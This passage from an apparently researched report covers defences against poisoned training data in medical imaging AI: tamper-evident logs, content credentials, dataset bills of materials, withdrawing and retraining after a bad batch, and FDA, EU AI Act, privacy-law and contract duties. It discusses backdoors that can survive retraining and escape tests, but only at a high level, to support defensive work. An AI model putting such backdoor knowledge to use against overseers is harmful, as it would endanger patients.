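Only the archive itself has to adopt such a log, and Bennett and colleagues were already using theirs for real submissions in 2018. But the log can't show what happened to a scan before it reached the archive. Anyone who controlled the database might also be able to rewrite the log. An archive can make this harder by linking the entries, so that each new code cᵢ depends on the entry eᵢ and the previous code:

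cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Changing an old entry changes every later code. If the archive regularly sends the latest code to an outside organisation, it can't secretly rewrite anything recorded before the last time it sent one.

A blockchain uses the same kind of chain, but many participants hold copies and agree on new entries. *Integrating medical imaging datasets with blockchain wallets*, a 2026 case study on COVID-19 patients with severe lung failure, keeps the encrypted scans outside the blockchain, which records consent checks and every attempt to retrieve a scan, including failed ones. The system saves corrections to reports as new FHIR versions with Provenance links.

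Other proposals focus on the images. *Secure near-lossless medical image compression and encryption with image-specific post-quantum key management* (Yadav and Arakeri, 2026) combines blockchain verification with compression and encryption for sending scans between hospitals. Maertens and colleagues suggest using digital signatures or a blockchain to establish where public datasets came from.

Clunie lists blockchain among "purported panaceas" and warns against treating healthcare like banking. The warning is reasonable for data poisoning, because a blockchain would preserve the hash of a poisoned scan as reliably as that of a clean one. A blockchain is most useful when the participants don't trust any single organisation to keep the log. A hospital, a vendor and a developer could get much the same protection from signed manifests and a timestamping service, without joining one system.

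### Content credentials

Content credentials attach a signed manifest to a photograph, video or sound recording. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that the manifest contains statements about the file's origin and edits, and that a signature binds them to the file. Whether to believe the statements depends on who signed them.

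*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Leica released the first consumer camera with content credentials in October 2023, that Adobe includes them in its software, and that image generators attach them to their output. Its examples do not include medical scanners. For now, content credentials seem most relevant to photographs of skin lesions and to synthetic X-rays, which could arrive with a credential naming the generator.

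A dishonest supplier could easily remove that credential, because a screenshot, re-encoding or most kinds of upload will strip it. Honest developers also lose credentials when they shrink and convert images, so no one can tell from a missing credential whether an image is real. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that C2PA's integrity check can leave out parts of a file, and that C2PA was not designed to determine whether content is authentic. A credential can still be useful when present. If it describes an unedited photograph but the pixels show signs of editing, the developer has a specific reason to investigate.

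Credentials can also reveal too much, such as where someone took a photograph. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) presents a method that replaces the exact location with a proof that it lies within a certain distance of a public reference point. The proof takes seconds to make and milliseconds to check. A hospital could perhaps use the same method to show that a photograph came from its region without naming the clinic.

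### Withdrawing a bad batch

A dataset bill of materials lists every batch of data in a training set, with its supplier, version, hash, licence and processing steps. The idea comes from software, where companies list the components of each program so that they can find every product that contains a faulty component. Two formats for these software lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe datasets. The developer has to compile the list but depends on vendors to say what is in their products. An entry such as "chest CTs, various hospitals" would not help the developer trace a fault.

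Suppose the hospital in the earlier example discovers that an employee altered some of its 1,000 scans. It sends the vendor a notice with the hashes of the whole batch. It should sign this notice, because an attacker could use a forged one to make developers throw away good data. The vendor searches its manifests, finds that the batch went into release 3 of its dataset, and tells everyone who bought that release.

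The developer then looks for the hashes in its own records. If it converted the scans to PNG, it also needs a table that links each PNG file to the DICOM file it came from. Pixel hashes may find further copies that arrived through another vendor, as long as nobody changed the pixels. After that, the developer has to find every model that the batch could have influenced:

| Model | Training data | Effect of the bad batch |
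|---|---|---|
| A | Release 3 | Direct |
| B | Model A, fine-tuned on another hospital's scans | Inherited from model A |
| C | New scans that model A labelled | Possible, through false labels |
| D | Release 2, which did not include the batch | None |

A list of each model's training files would identify only model A. To find B and C, the developer also needs to record which model each new model started from and where its labels came from.

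The developer should remove the batch and retrain model A from scratch, then repeat the fine-tuning to replace model B. For model C, radiologists would have to check the labels, or the new model A could reassign them. If the batch had entered only during fine-tuning, the developer could go back to the version saved just before that step. Continuing to train the old models on clean data would take less computing, but backdoors sometimes survive this. The developer also has to recalculate any test results that used the withdrawn scans.

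Retraining requires an exact copy of the remaining data. Maertens and colleagues advise developers of clinical AI to keep a copy of each dataset they use, or at least record its version and date, because public datasets change. Berghoff and colleagues hold that developers must document how they collected and processed their data so that faults can be traced, whether or not the law requires it. The developer should also record the hash of each finished model and which hospitals received it, so that those hospitals can check whether they are running an affected version.

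Good records also limit how much data the developer loses when a batch is suspect. Suppose a vendor supplied 40,000 of the developer's 100,000 training scans, and 960 of those came from the suspect batch. With good records, the developer can remove the 960 and keep the vendor's other 39,040. If the vendor mixed its sources and kept no record of them, the developer may have to discard all 40,000 or keep using a model it has reason to distrust.

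## Legal duties, sector guidance and supplier contracts

A developer can trace and withdraw a bad batch of data only if its suppliers keep records and share them. Some suppliers will do so only if a law or contract requires it. As of December 2026, few binding rules in the United States or the European Union address poisoned training data, and the most detailed recommendations are in non-binding guidance.

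### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, which includes most software that looks for disease in scans. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft published for comment, lists data poisoning as a cybersecurity risk. To control the risk, the FDA suggests that manufacturers authenticate and clean their data, look for anomalies and check files with cryptographic hashes.

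The draft's advice on data management may be more useful against poisoning, although the FDA wrote it mainly to judge data quality and bias. A manufacturer applying to sell an AI device should name the clinical sites that supplied its data, give the dates of collection and justify the use of any existing database. It should also describe how it removed duplicates and incorrect records, who annotated the data and how any synthetic records were generated. A manufacturer could not name the sites if it bought scans from a vendor that hides its sources.

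The FDA also recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data. This would keep a poisoned site's false labels out of the test, but the test would still usually miss a backdoor.

None of this is binding. In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something but does not require it. This document is also still a draft for comment, according to Blue Goat Cyber, a consultancy that last reviewed its status on 22 October 2026.

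The binding duties come from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which applies to manufacturers of "cyber devices". These are roughly devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be open to attack. Their manufacturers must plan how to handle vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a software bill of materials. Section 524B does not mention training data, and a software bill of materials lists programs, not datasets. The FDA presents its advice on poisoning as one way to meet these duties, but manufacturers can choose another.

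The FDA's general guidance on device cybersecurity is also advisory. The 2025 draft relies on the 2023 version, whose security objectives include data authenticity and integrity. The FDA has since revised that guidance, including in June 2025, when it added advice on section 524B.

FDA reviewers may expect more than the law explicitly requires. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the agency's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions on data poisoning. Some questions concerned products that do not connect to the internet. The firm advises device companies and gives no count, so the claim reflects its impression of its own cases. Still, a manufacturer that cannot say where its data came from may struggle to answer such questions.

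Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. A poisoned model that missed tumours could lead to such reports, but only after it had harmed patients and someone had blamed the software. Manufacturers must also run a quality system, but the FDA generally does not check that system when it reviews a 510(k), the usual application for AI devices.

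### The EU AI Act

European law is more explicit. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to manage the origin, collection, labelling and cleaning of the data they use for training, validation and testing. The data must be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and specifically includes data poisoning. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components.

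Abtahi and colleagues object that the Act does not specifically require adversarial testing (tests that imitate an attacker) of medical devices. They are right, but Article 15 does require measures against poisoning. It leaves the choice of measures to the developer, who could comply by doing anything from hashing files to auditing suppliers.

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, as a European Parliament summary confirms. The original date was a year earlier.

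Even then, an AI system in a medical device will count as high-risk only if an outside body must assess the device, which excludes many of the simplest products. Systems already on the market also have a grace period, which the amendment clarified, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The European Commission could also narrow these duties before they take effect. Under a new provision, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. It must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Abtahi and colleagues find no specific requirement for adversarial testing in the EU's medical device law either, so the Commission would have some difficulty showing that this law fully substitutes for Article 15.

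A separate bill, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would simplify the medical device rules and move them to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Most of the Act does not apply directly to laws in that part, and each law has to adopt matching requirements of its own. The July 2026 amendment still treats medical devices as belonging to their current part of the list.

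Article 25 may also apply to purchased data. It requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply its tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. The article does not mention datasets, so a data vendor might argue that a collection of scans is not a component. If Article 25 does cover datasets, some of the contract terms discussed below would be legally required, not just good practice.

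### What guidance asks of data suppliers

In the United States, the most detailed advice for the health sector is the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The council is a coalition of private organisations that advises the government, and its cybersecurity group has more than 480 members, including hospitals, insurers and device makers. The guide is voluntary and is meant for hospitals and other health organisations that buy AI products. It excludes AI they develop themselves.

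The council recommends that buyers ask the vendor before a purchase where its training data came from, how it checked the data's quality, and whether anyone can trace the data from source to model output. Buyers should also ask about synthetic data, de-identification methods, controls against data poisoning, and how the vendor evaluates its own suppliers. A hospital several steps away from the original scans could learn from the last answer whether anyone in between had examined them. Small and rural hospitals can limit themselves to a set of basic questions, which is realistic but may leave those with the fewest experts knowing the least about their vendors' data.

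*AI Data Security* (2025) deals more directly with datasets. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote this information sheet with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that suppliers sign the original data, that whoever changes it sign the new version, and that a permanent log record every change. A developer who crops or resizes an image and keeps the result should store it as a new entry rather than overwrite the original. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate, and if the check fails, stop and audit the data.

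The agencies also advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a vendor could sign it honestly without having looked very hard, and it doesn't prevent a vendor from lying. It would be more useful if it listed the checks the vendor had made. The agencies suggest something similar for filtering, where suppliers should ideally describe their methods and provide test results.

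Some of the sheet's advice is poorly suited to backdoors. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples, which could dilute ordinary misinformation but would probably do little against a rare trigger. They also treat an abrupt change in a model's performance as a sign of attack and a gradual one as a sign of drift, the decline that occurs as a model's input data changes, but a backdoor might cause neither kind of change.

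NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, published in March 2026, is joint guidance from agencies in eight countries. It recommends keeping outside data on an isolated system until automated tests have screened it for problems, including poisoning.

The same guidance states that attackers are already poisoning AI training data and cites *AI Data Security* as confirmation, but that sheet describes attack methods and research on them, not incidents. The guidance also mentions research from 2025 in which several organisations reported being victims, but it does not name them or give details. Neither document describes a poisoned clinical dataset.

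### Whether privacy law shields attackers

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to detect. Their main example is a hypothetical attack in which hundreds of recruits tell doctors a scripted story. To detect it, a hospital would have to compare many patients' records. Abtahi and colleagues write that HIPAA and the GDPR restrict such comparisons without consent or a clear legal basis, and that a hospital might need the results of the comparison to justify making it.

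In the United States, HIPAA lets a hospital use identifiable records for its own "health care operations" without asking each patient. These operations include quality assessment and fraud detection, so a check on records before the hospital retrains its own model would probably qualify. If the hospital treats the work as research, it needs further safeguards, such as de-identification or approval by an ethics board.

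HIPAA also gives hospitals a reason to check for tampering. It requires technical and administrative safeguards, as TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance tackles third-party AI risk* notes, and these include protecting electronic records from improper alteration. HIPAA no longer restricts the use of records once a hospital has properly de-identified them, so a developer can search purchased scans for duplicates or suspicious patterns unless its contract forbids it.

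The GDPR is stricter because a hospital needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception to Article 9, which otherwise prohibits the use of health data. Abtahi and colleagues cite "legitimate interests" as the legal basis, but public hospitals generally cannot rely on this for their official tasks and would need a different one. They also cite the Article 9 exception for public health, which covers the quality and safety of health care and medical devices. This exception suits a search for poisoned records, but it applies only where EU or national law provides for such processing, so a search that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another.

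They also cite Article 22 to support the view that some automated analysis of patients requires explicit consent. That article covers decisions about a person that are made solely by a computer and have legal or similarly serious effects. If software flags a record and a data manager leaves it out of the training set, the patient's care does not change. Article 22 could apply to refusing the patient an appointment, which anti-discrimination law would also limit. A hospital can avoid much of the difficulty by limiting its response to the dataset.

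The AI Act also lets developers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. In 2026 the European Union extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, which could include hospitals. A model poisoned to miss disease in one group of patients would look biased, so a lawful search for bias might expose it, but the permission does not cover a general search for attackers.

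Much of the obstacle is therefore institutional caution. Abtahi and colleagues write, without giving figures, that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they worry about compliance. They accept that hospitals could run such searches by setting up a formal monitoring protocol and documenting their reasons. They stress that their reading of the law is not legal advice.

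The argument is stronger when several hospitals are involved, because each needs a lawful reason both to share identifiable records and to analyse them. The European Health Data Space is a planned system connecting health data across the 27 EU countries. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the measures that put it into operation, and Abtahi and colleagues suggest that these include security requirements and joint searches for anomalies by national authorities.

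Privacy law probably helps an attacker more by leading hospitals to delete information than by forbidding later checks. Nobody forbade the EURAD team to check its scans later, for example, but the team can no longer trace a suspect scan to its patient.

### Contract terms for purchased data

A developer can use a contract to ask for the same things where the law doesn't require them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council designed its clauses for hospitals that buy AI products, so a developer that buys scans would need to adapt them. The table shows what published guidance contains and, in the right-hand column, what else the technical checks described earlier would require. The entries in that column are inferences.

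| Term | In published guidance | Needed for purchased scans |
|---|---|---|
| Named sources | Health Sector Coordinating Council: a list of all data providers; FDA: the names of clinical sites | The hospital, annotators and any broker behind each batch |
| Audit rights | Health Sector Coordinating Council: audits of security controls and of how AI systems use patient data | An independent comparison of randomly chosen scans with hospital records |
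| Notice of changes | Health Sector Coordinating Council: notice of changes to training data, models and suppliers | Notice of corrected labels, replaced files and new de-identification software |
| Retained originals | NSA: signed originals, with lasting changes saved as new entries | Original scans, and a protected link to the delivered copies, for as long as a model is in use |
| Notice of incidents | Health Sector Coordinating Council: a deadline such as 24–48 hours; NCSC-NZ: a report on discovery | Notice of suspected false or altered records, with their hashes |

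An audit clause should state how many records the auditor may check, because a sample of 20 would probably miss a few hundred altered scans in a large batch. The auditor also needs access to the hospital, which the vendor can grant only if its contract with the hospital allows it. Confidentiality can block a review, as it did with Surgisphere, so a developer should ask for evidence of the hospital's agreement before paying.

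Hospitals usually have to keep patients' scans for years, so retaining the originals should add little expense. The record linking each original to its de-identified copy is more likely to be lost. The contract could require the hospital to keep that record, so that neither the vendor nor the developer would hold it.

Ordinary privacy clauses can make data poisoning harder to investigate or correct. The council recommends that an AI vendor return or destroy a hospital's data when their contract ends. If a data licence contained a similar clause, the developer might have to delete the scans while hospitals were still using the model, and then could not retrain it if someone later reported a bad batch. The contract could let the developer keep a secure copy for that purpose, or at least the manifests and hashes. A ban on identifying patients should likewise include an exception that lets someone,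 preferably the hospital, check whether two datasets contain the same person.

A deadline for reporting incidents starts only when someone discovers the problem. Discovery could take months, so the definition of an incident matters more than whether the deadline is 24 or 48 hours. The council's examples of incidents are model failures, bias events and data breaches. A vendor that found altered labels but no stolen data might conclude that it had nothing to report, unless the contract said otherwise. The duty to report should also continue after the licence ends.

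Buyers cannot always insist on such terms. The council complains of vendors that impose one-sided contracts or refuse to sign a hospital's privacy agreement, and a small developer may have even less influence over the owner of a rare dataset. Someone who downloads a free copy from Kaggle may have no supplier to negotiate with. A buyer can still learn something from a refusal. A vendor may have good commercial reasons to hide its hospitals' identities from customers, but those reasons are much weaker for hiding them from an independent auditor bound to secrecy.
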